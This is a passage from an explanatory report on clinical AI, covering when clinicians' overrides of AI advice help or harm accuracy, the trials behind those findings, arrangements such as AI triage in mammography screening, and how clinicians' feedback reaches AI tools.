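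These figures are at best a rough guide to overriding. They don't show whether a clinician changed an earlier reading after seeing the report, so some of the agreement may be deference. The two assessments also differed slightly, since the software estimated whether an artery was at least 70% blocked, while the clinician looked for parts of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress. The comparison doesn't establish which was right when they disagreed.

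Disagreement was more common for patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or known coronary disease. This fits the reasons cardiologists give for rejecting AI advice. Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 UK consultants, who mostly attributed disagreements to the AI lacking information about the patient's history, other illnesses and wider circumstances. When the AI contradicted them, they said they would keep their own view for the moment and look for more evidence by ordering another test, rechecking the data or asking a colleague. This is often better than accepting or overriding the AI's advice.

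The survey also asked how confident the consultants would have to be in their own diagnosis to disregard the AI, and the answer was 65% to 69%. Whether that threshold is sensible depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the AI is right in 80% of cases like this one, and its mistakes are unrelated to the cardiologist's. A cardiologist who is 67% sure, and whose confidence is accurate, then learns that the AI disagrees. Either the cardiologist is right and the AI wrong (0.67 × 0.20 = 0.134), or the reverse (0.33 × 0.80 = 0.264). The cardiologist therefore has only about a one-in-three chance of being right, and would need to have been more than 80% sure for overriding the AI to be the better choice.

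Consultants who trusted AI more wanted to be more confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI, by nearly 8 percentage points for each step on a five-point trust scale. Mahdavi and colleagues call this a paradox, but it seems reasonable to me because a more reliable adviser should be harder to overrule, though the consultants' trust may be misplaced.

### A correct AI that changed little

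Clinicians can reject advice that would have helped them, and a study of aortic stenosis shows how harmful this can be. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and severe cases are often fatal without treatment. Most severe cases show a large pressure difference, or gradient, across the valve. Doctors often miss severe cases in which the gradient stays low, for instance because the heart is pumping weakly.

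*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for severe disease in heart ultrasound measurements. Five cardiologists at one US hospital read 200 scans, 100 of them from patients whom an expert panel had judged to have severe stenosis. They read the scans again at least four weeks later, so that the researchers could compare readings made with and without the AI's assessment.

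The software flagged all 100 severe cases. The five cardiologists caught 79.4% of them without it and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the software, they rejected a correct flag in about one in six severe cases. On low-gradient cases, where they most needed help, they caught 66.4% without it and 71.7% with it. Two of the five improved significantly, and none followed the software consistently. All five got faster, by 24% on average, so the software did influence how they worked.

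The perfect score somewhat overstates the software's ability, because the study defined low-gradient severe stenosis by measurements the software uses, such as the area of the valve opening, and the software has the treatment guidelines built in. It also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. Playford and colleagues, who developed the software, say that these patients had signs of heart damage and may deserve a closer look. But the cardiologists had no way of knowing that the software was right about every severe case, so one who saw such flags could reasonably have concluded that it flagged too many patients.

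Playford and colleagues suspect entrenched habits. One of the five readers had low accuracy that didn't improve with the AI. When the researchers excluded this reader, the improvement among the other four became statistically significant. But they made this choice after seeing the results, and removing the worst performer from a group of five will usually make the group's results look better.

### Algorithm aversion

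Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their forecasting experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, and many preferred a human forecaster who did worse.

The cardiologists' behaviour may reflect algorithm aversion, or just people's general tendency to give their own opinion more weight than anyone else's. If it was the second, a cardiologist who ignored the software might have ignored a colleague too. A 2021 experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. So the radiologists were prejudiced against AI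 advice, but wrong advice still misled them under either label.

I doubt that aversion is a fixed trait of doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues report in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that the share of participants open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they used it for an hour in a diagnostic trial. These participants had volunteered for an AI study, so few of them can have been very averse to begin with. Chanda's dermatology experiment suggests a simpler influence, because physicians adopted correct answers much more readily when a cited source seemed to support them. The aortic stenosis software might have persuaded more cardiologists if they had found its reasons convincing.

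### When does review help?

Whether overrides help on balance depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The clinician spoils a share *f* of its right answers by changing them to wrong ones, and repairs a share *d* of its wrong answers. The right answers that survive review make up *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, and the repaired ones make up (1 − *a*)*d*. So the accuracy after review is

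*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

Without review it would be *a*. Review therefore adds (1 − *a*)*d* and costs *af*, and it helps only if

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. An AI that is right 80% of the time gives four, so overruling it improves accuracy only if the clinician is more than four times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to change a given right answer to a wrong one. The ratio is 19 for an AI that is right 95% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

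A clinician who corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes only 5% of its correct answers would be performing well by the standards of most experiments.

| AI alone | After this clinician's review | Largest share of right answers a clinician could spoil and still break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 86% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.75% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 94.55% | 0.5% |

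The same clinician raises the weakest system's accuracy by six percentage points but lowers the strongest system's by more than four. If an AI is 95% accurate, then over 1,000 cases the clinician corrects 25 of its 50 errors but changes about 47 of its 950 right answers to wrong ones. This clinician improves accuracy only when the AI is less than about 91% accurate.

In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, human review went from harmful to helpful as the AI's accuracy fell. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants who saw its advice were only 81% accurate, so they must have rejected at least 10% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Once the AI's accuracy fell to 60% or below, their review improved the decisions.

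A hospital that replaces an 80% accurate AI with a 95% accurate one, but keeps the same reviewers with the same habits, can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one. Accuracy after review would still rise from 86% to 92.75%, so the harm might go unnoticed.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors as equal. In the 95% example, review is still worthwhile if the errors it corrects are, on average, more than about 1.9 times as harmful as the errors it introduces. This is quite possible, since a cardiologist who catches a missed severe stenosis may save a life, while one who wrongly calls in a patient for another scan wastes an afternoon. But the errors that review introduces can also be the more harmful ones, as they were when the cardiologists in Playford's study rejected correct flags.

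The formula also treats *f* and *d* as fixed, but they depend on the case. A clinician who has information the AI lacks, such as an allergy missing from the record, can correct an error with little risk of changing a right answer to a wrong one, but that advantage disappears when both are working from the same image and the same information. This suggests that clinicians should override freely when they have additional information, and be much more hesitant when they merely read the same evidence differently. That policy follows from the arithmetic, though I don't think any of these studies tests it directly.

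*d* may also fall as the AI improves, if the remaining errors are subtle or reviewers become less watchful. Less watchful reviewers could also have a lower *f*, since a reviewer who accepts every AI output never changes a correct one to a wrong one.

Some cases are beyond the AI's competence, and its average accuracy doesn't reflect them. In the PROTEUS trial, EchoGo Pro rejected 222 of 854 scans (26%), while clinicians found only 10 inconclusive. Clinicians read 38 of the rejected scans as positive. A hospital needs someone to read these scans however accurate the software is on the rest. Rejecting a scan is also safer than giving a confident answer about a case the software can't handle, because the clinician would then have to recognise that the software couldn't handle it.

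A clinician and an AI can also disagree without one overruling the other. Mahdavi and colleagues calculated that counting a positive from either as a positive would raise the share of patients with a positive result from 17.9% to 22.1%. That rule would catch disease that only one of them detects, but it would also lead to more tests on healthy people, so it makes most sense when a follow-up test is cheap and safe.

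### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Comparing doctors who use AI with the AI alone shows whether the doctors' review is worth having. This is easy to confuse with comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, which shows whether the AI is worth having. The Swedish MASAI trial, for example, made only the second comparison, because it had no group in which the AI read the mammograms by itself.

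The trial by Everett and colleagues made both comparisons. It followed a 2024 study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which found that doctors who could consult a language model diagnosed written cases no better than doctors without it, and much worse than the model alone. One possible explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use the model. So Everett and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 standing instructions that made it work more like a colleague. It analysed the case, listed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion.

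Seventy US doctors, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote down their own answers, then consulted the AI and could revise them. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
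| Doctors who consulted the AI after answering | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median rounded up. The doctors clearly did better with the AI than without it. They did not do better than the AI alone, and the differences between the AI's score and theirs were not statistically significant. The AI's score comes from only 30 graded answers, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the doctors' involvement.

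Among the doctors who answered before consulting the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. Most of the falls were by one point out of four. We would expect many more gains than losses, since the AI scored 12 points higher than these doctors.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to how they set up the collaboration, because the cases were the same and the model alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the doctors also differed, with 32% in the earlier trial never having used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The group who revised their answers also looked at each case twice, and no other group did so without AI, so some of their seven points may come from thinking again.

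The AI's second opinion was less independent than it appeared. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI answered first. The model apparently failed to follow its instructions to ignore the doctor's answers when forming its own view. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore be seeing their own opinion repeated. The AI is also less likely to raise a diagnosis the doctor never considered, which makes it a weaker check on the doctor.

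Written cases favour the AI because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which facts to include. A doctor's advantage may lie in doing those things. But GPT-4 is now an old model; Everett and colleagues enrolled their participants between December 2024 and January 2025. If a current system is right more often on the same kind of case, the formula requires more of the doctors who review it. The trial can't show whether they would meet that requirement.

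### A system that nobody may override

In Australia, by contrast, people reportedly cannot overrule the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses to decide how much home care an older person can get and how urgently. The ABC's *Four Corners* programme investigated the tool in August 2026. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026), the presenter told the aged care minister, Sam Rae, that families, assessors and clinicians had described the system to *Four Corners* as failing. The presenter also raised the concern that nobody could override its final decision.

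ANAO's *aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office, describes a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels. A trained assessor, usually visiting the person at home, enters the information, and the software applies the rules. The tool isn't clinical AI in the sense of software that learns from examples, but it clearly raises the question of override, because an assessor who has met the person and can see that the result is wrong still can't change it.

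According to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, the original plan, set out in official guidance from May 2025, let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and the tool had buttons for doing so. Under the law now in force, a human official formally makes each decision but has no power to disagree with the result. Officials must set a person's classification level by the criteria and procedures in the rules, according to internal notes from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026).

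Rae defended this as fair. Under the old system, he said, older people weren't being assessed by the same criteria, and "everybody has to play by the same rules". This is a serious argument, because if assessors could override the tool at will, two people with the same needs might get different care depending on who visited them, and assessors might be more generous to families who complained. The accuracy formula doesn't measure this kind of consistency.

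However, rigid rules fail people whose circumstances the rule-makers didn't anticipate. The Aged Care Guide reports that the tool repeatedly failed to identify rapidly worsening cases as urgent, and that the government created a separate priority pathway in June 2026 for people with motor neurone disease. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have dealt with such cases individually, without waiting for the government to change the rules.

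In July the Senate passed a bill to restore human override, according to *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (Australian Greens, 2026), a statement from a party that co-sponsored the bill. In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). In November a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026).

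None of this shows that overrides would make the decisions more accurate on average. Assessors' complaints show only that they disagree with the tool, and the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one. A ban on overrides sets both *f* and *d* to zero, so the system is exactly as accurate as the tool, but nobody has published the tool's accuracy.

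The government prefers a narrower route for reviewing exceptional cases, which it expects to open in January 2027. The arithmetic offers some support for this, because unusual cases are the ones a fixed rule is most likely to get wrong and where an assessor's knowledge of the person helps most, so *d* should be high and *f* low. However, the route would not help someone whose case looks ordinary but whom the tool has misjudged, and a review that takes months may come too late for a person who is deteriorating quickly.

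## Which ways of arranging the review help clinicians catch errors?

The strongest evidence is for using AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Attempts to make individual reviewers more careful have had mixed results, and the most encouraging results come from single experiments. In the accuracy formula, a good arrangement raises *d*, the share of AI errors that clinicians correct, enough to more than offset any rise in *f*, the share of correct AI answers that they change to wrong ones. Few studies measure *d* and *f* separately.

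### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing should work because clinicians who commit to an answer first can compare it with the AI's. Medicine and aviation used similar techniques long before AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. It also notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

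According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the bias in an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing was least effective for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

The results on diagnosis aren't much better. Answering before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect Schlicker's participants or Pesapane's radiologists when that advice was wrong. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no clear difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

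Answering first also took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. When the researchers left out six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew from about one minute to a minute and a half.

The AI in that trial was usually better than the doctors, so being influenced by it early probably helped them. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better against bad advice. Doraiswamy and Benioff, who assessed a tool for reading MRI scans, still advise radiologists to read the scan carefully first and then use the tool as a second opinion. Reading first also gives the hospital a record of what the clinician thought without the AI.

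### An alert only when the AI disagrees

Radiologists in German breast screening have tried a version of this on a much larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each examination, radiologists could choose whether to use viewing software with AI support. If they did, they read the images without any marks. When a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert pointed to the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

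The software showed this alert 2,233 times among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with AI support, or in less than 1% of examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. About one alert in eleven therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a far better rate than that of most drug-safety alerts. Examinations that triggered the alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified.

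However, the alert catches only the radiologist's errors, not cancers that the AI misses. The software may even make these cancers harder to catch, because it also labels more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and radiologists spent a median of only 16 seconds on those examinations.

Radiologists who saw the software's assessments found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations it labelled normal, or about 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where the software made the same assessment but radiologists didn't see it, they found 25 among 107,164, or about 23 per 100,000. The lower rate with AI could reflect automation bias, but this is weak evidence because there were only 45 cancers in total and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. Among examinations the software labelled normal, radiologists recalled women for further tests slightly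 more often in the AI group than in the control group, which doesn't suggest carelessness.

### Traffic lights on a language model's advice

An alert can also warn a clinician that the AI itself may be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of planted errors. In a similar set-up, they planted serious errors in the advice on three of six written cases, but this time 72 physicians trained in AI took part and the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1.

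Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw a nudge (a cue that steers people's attention without restricting what they can do). The nudge consisted of a line at the top giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, plus a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings to set the light's color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

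Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. Under the registered plan, both groups would have the same session of about 75 minutes, so the nudge apparently doesn't require much extra time.

This result is promising, but it depends on how well the three models could detect the planted errors. If most of the flawed recommendations got red lights, a physician could do well just by trusting the lights. Real ChatGPT errors might be harder to detect, because one of the three raters is the model that wrote the recommendations, and the other two may miss some of the same errors. A wrong answer with a green light could then be more persuasive than one with no light.

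The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so we don't know whether the accuracy figure helped. A high figure could do harm, as the advertised 96% may have done in Schlicker's experiment.

### Explanations, image marks and displayed uncertainty

Explanations often make an AI's wrong answers more convincing to clinicians, although they should help clinicians catch errors by exposing the bad reasoning behind them. Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI, but can also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

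Explanations can also fail to undo the harm from a bad model. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations only partly helped. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a newer study of primary care physicians and lay people, which found that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

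The effort of checking may account for much of this. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A mark on an X-ray can save effort because the radiologist only has to look at the marked spot, though marks don't help when the AI misses something. Plausible medical reasoning often saves no effort, since a doctor may have to work through the whole case to find the flaw.

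A system can also show how uncertain it is, as the traffic light did. This helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A badly calibrated display directs the clinician's attention to the wrong cases.

### Telling physicians that they are responsible

Many hospitals remind clinicians that they remain responsible for decisions made with AI, hoping that this will make them check more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several such statements online with 96 physicians in China, 24 in each group.

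Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam and rated their confidence. They then saw GPT-5.2's answer and reasoning, and could revise their diagnosis if its answer differed from theirs. The groups differed only in the system's messages about how physicians and AI developers shared responsibility. In the "dynamic" group, reminders about accountability appeared when the physician's diagnosis differed from the AI's.

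| Responsibility statement | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4 points |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, but the groups were so small that the trial could have missed an effect of nine points in either direction. Equal responsibility may have made physicians less accurate, and it clearly worsened the match between their confidence and their accuracy. Dynamic responsibility improved both their accuracy and that match.

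It is less clear that the dynamic group got better at catching AI errors, because Liu and Wu don't report separately what physicians did when the AI was wrong. Language models tend to do well on licensing exams, so most of the advice was probably right, and the dynamic group may have improved mainly by accepting more of it. Physicians in that group did change their answers more often than the control group.

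But the equal-responsibility group changed its answers about as often and ended up with the lowest accuracy, although the groups had started out about equal. It is hard to see why similar advice would help one group and hurt the other. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt.

### Letting AI decide how many people look

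European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women don't have cancer. AI could save much of that effort by selecting only the riskiest images for a second reading. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (7.2% of the total). Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks on the image stayed hidden until they chose to display them, which they were instructed to do at the end of the reading.

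The trial team showed radiologists the score early to make them more suspicious of high-risk images, so that they would miss fewer cancers, and less suspicious of low-risk ones, so that they would raise fewer false alarms. In effect, the design tries to use people's tendency to follow the AI.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
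| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gives the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. There were fewer of these with AI support, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The difference could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows only that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

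Sensitivity was 80.5% (338 of 420 cancers) in the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the other group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients, since the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers found at screening would probably have been found in a later round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade non-invasive cancers, which suggests that the extra cancers weren't mainly harmless ones.

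Radiologists also rejected many of the AI's warnings. The software gave a special flag to about the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling every flagged woman would have caused several hundred more false alarms.

#### Leaving some images unread

The next step is to have no radiologist read the lowest-risk images. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) tested this in Spain with 31,301 women. Every woman's examination went through both standard double reading and a second process in which the AI cleared low-risk cases alone and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower in the second process, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the second process recalled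 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's requirement that recalls be no worse. Some of the time saved on reading would therefore go into further tests, and more women without cancer would have a worrying wait.

Radiologists seem to miss few cancers when they leave low-scoring images unread. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied AI to 99,489 past examinations in Norway. If nobody had read those scoring 1 to 5, radiologists would have read 55.4% fewer examinations, and the programme would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers it found. Leaving scores of 6 and 7 unread as well would have spared radiologists another 15,297 examinations and missed six more cancers. Radiologists would have to read about 2,500 of those additional examinations to find one cancer, and their time might do more good on riskier images.

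The UK is testing a different arrangement, in which AI replaces the second reader of mammograms. RSNA reports an analysis in which this cut the workload by 48.7% but slightly reduced sensitivity. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites, which should produce much more precise results.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

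A hospital that adopts any of these arrangements still won't know how many AI errors its clinicians miss. It could find out with seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real cases. Airports do something similar, called threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

Suppose a radiology department reads 10,000 chest X-rays a month with AI. It mixes in 50 old films that show a proven abnormality, each with a false "normal" result from the AI, and radiologists catch 35 of them, or 70%. In the same month, they correct 28 real AI errors of this kind. If real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones, the AI made about 40 (28 ÷ 0.7), and radiologists missed about 12.

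The estimate is rough because only 50 errors were planted. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, which would mean between about 7 and 22 missed errors. The department still learns much more from this estimate than it could from the 28 corrections alone.

The catch rate estimates *d*. To estimate *f*, the department would also need to add films on which the AI is known to be right, and count how often radiologists change its answer. This takes many more films. If the AI is 95% accurate and *d* is 70%, review helps only if *f* is below about 3.7%. Fifty films are too few to distinguish an *f* of 2% from one of 5%.

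Planting errors might also make clinicians more watchful, since the 50 planted errors in this example more than double the number radiologists encounter. But the measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate without planted errors. It would also be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

The extra reading would take less than an hour a month at one minute per film. It is harder to ensure that a planted error never reaches a patient's record or leads to treatment, so the example uses old films rather than current patients' films.

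In a UK scheme called PERFORMS, breast-screening readers regularly work through sets of mammograms with known answers, but they know they are being tested. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. Neither the scheme nor this kind of training shows how carefully clinicians check the AI on an ordinary working day.

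### Which results have researchers replicated?

Several teams have found that AI-supported breast screening detects more cancers. The increase was 29% in MASAI, about 18% in Germany and 15% in Spain. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, with increases of only 4% to 5%. These programmes used different software and different rules for who reads which mammograms, so the general finding is well supported, but no single design has been replicated. MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported when AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* covered its final results.

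More than one study has also found that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. Studies of cognitive forcing have had conflicting results, so a hospital shouldn't assume that it will work for a new task.

The evidence for the traffic-light nudge and for dynamic responsibility comes from one experiment each, with fewer than 100 physicians and a handful of written cases. Both methods work only if clinicians keep noticing a prompt. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken their reminders over time, and prescribers' response to drug-safety alerts suggests the risk is serious.

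## How does clinicians' feedback reach an AI system, and does it improve it?

Most clinical AI doesn't learn from corrections on its own. Feedback reaches a system only through the people who maintain it, and in routine practice clinicians send them feedback on roughly one or two uses in a hundred. Reports have led to fixes for particular faults, such as a note-writing tool confusing a patient with her father. There is much less evidence that feedback makes a system more accurate overall, because developers usually change several other things at the same time.

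### One report, from the complaint to the fix

Canvas Medical, a US company that sells electronic health records, makes Hyperscribe, an AI tool that listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company did with 107 comments that clinicians left between September and December 2025. One clinician wrote that the history was nearly perfect, except that Hyperscribe had recorded the father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own.

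Hyperscribe works in stages and keeps a log of each. It transcribes the audio, picks out what belongs in the record, fills in the details and makes the entries. The project team traced the mistake to the second stage, where the prompt (the written instructions a language model receives with each task) was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and switched to speech-recognition software better at telling voices apart.

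Before a release, the company runs the new version on 823 test cases, most of them real consultations, and scores the notes against criteria written for each case. The tests are meant to catch fixes that break something else. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the criteria, and each new version costs about $3,600 to run and score. After the changes, complaints about the wrong speaker fell to two.

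Reports can get lost at any of these steps. The clinician may fix the note and tell nobody, or may send a report too vague to use. At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, doctors can question a language model about a patient's record and rate its answers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) lists every rating from a one-month pilot. Of the 22 negative ratings, six gave no reason and nine had no comment, and one of the comments read only "Not what I asked".

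The hospital's project team sorts reports as they come in and reviews them at monthly meetings, giving priority to serious faults such as wrong clinical reasoning. A hospital with thousands of comments might want software to sort them, but this can lose reports too. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), researchers used software to group 467 comments on an AI scribe by topic. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* that the software's first pass put 148 of the comments in a leftover category, although some clearly described safety problems.

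Even when a clinician reports a problem clearly, its cause may be hard to find. One Brussels doctor noticed that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology reports. The hospital's data system had not indexed the pathology results correctly, so changing the language model would not have helped. Canvas has a category for problems that need longer research, and its example is one patient's data appearing in another's record, with the cause still unclear.

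The last step is telling clinicians what came of their reports, because those who repeatedly hear nothing back will probably stop reporting. Canvas sometimes writes back to ask what the clinician expected, or to explain that the software is working as designed. Stanford's hospitals use a Microsoft Teams channel to answer questions and announce problems with their record assistant. But none of these studies measured how often clinicians who reported a fault learned the outcome.

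### How many clinicians report anything?

The UCSF figures cover 50,123 consultations between June 2024 and October 2025. Clinicians could comment on each drafted note inside the scribe's app and did so for 0.93% of consultations. Only 55 of the 470 physicians wrote a comment.

Stanford's assistant, like the one in Brussels, answers questions about a patient's record. Clinicians can click a thumbs up or thumbs down under each answer. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, found 1,196 such clicks in 74,729 interactions over about seven months.

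In Brussels, the feedback rate fell sharply after the pilot. The 28 volunteers in the pilot rated 5.8% of answers. When the hospital opened the assistant to everyone, 1,028 people used it over the next five months and rated less than 1% of answers. The hospital received 47 ratings during the one-month pilot and about 37 a month afterwards. Griot and colleagues think the volunteers were unusually keen and knew that researchers were watching them.

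A hospital can get more feedback by asking for it. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians agreed to review ten drafts from an AI scribe on each of two days. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that they completed 356 reviews, a little over half of what the project team had asked for. The median time to enter a review was 38 seconds.

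| System | Uses | Uses with feedback | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI scribe, UCSF | 50,123 consultations | 467 | 0.9% |
| Record assistant, Stanford | 74,729 interactions | 1,196 | 1.6% |
| Record assistant, Brussels (pilot) | 815 answers | 47 | 5.8% |
| Record assistant, Brussels (routine use) | 20,225 questions | 190 | 0.9% |
| AI scribe, UC Davis (reviews on request) | 7,545 notes | 356 | 4.7% |

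The requested reviews also suggest how much the voluntary comments miss. Physicians at Davis found that 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, about 2,700 of the UCSF scribe's drafts would have contained such an error, but physicians there sent only 467 comments on any subject. The comparison is rough because the two hospitals' physicians and software may differ, and the Davis physicians were volunteers who judged severity for themselves.

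### Silence and heavy reporters

Clinicians may not comment on an output because it was good or because they didn't notice an error. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct errors without reporting them, so silence doesn't mean they had no concerns. In Brussels, clinicians were busy, could carry on without rating anything, and had to click again to give a reason.

Some groups also give much less feedback than others. At Stanford, residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses were much more likely to rate it. A hospital that relied on these ratings would learn relatively little about how well the assistant serves residents, who may be among the least able to spot its mistakes.

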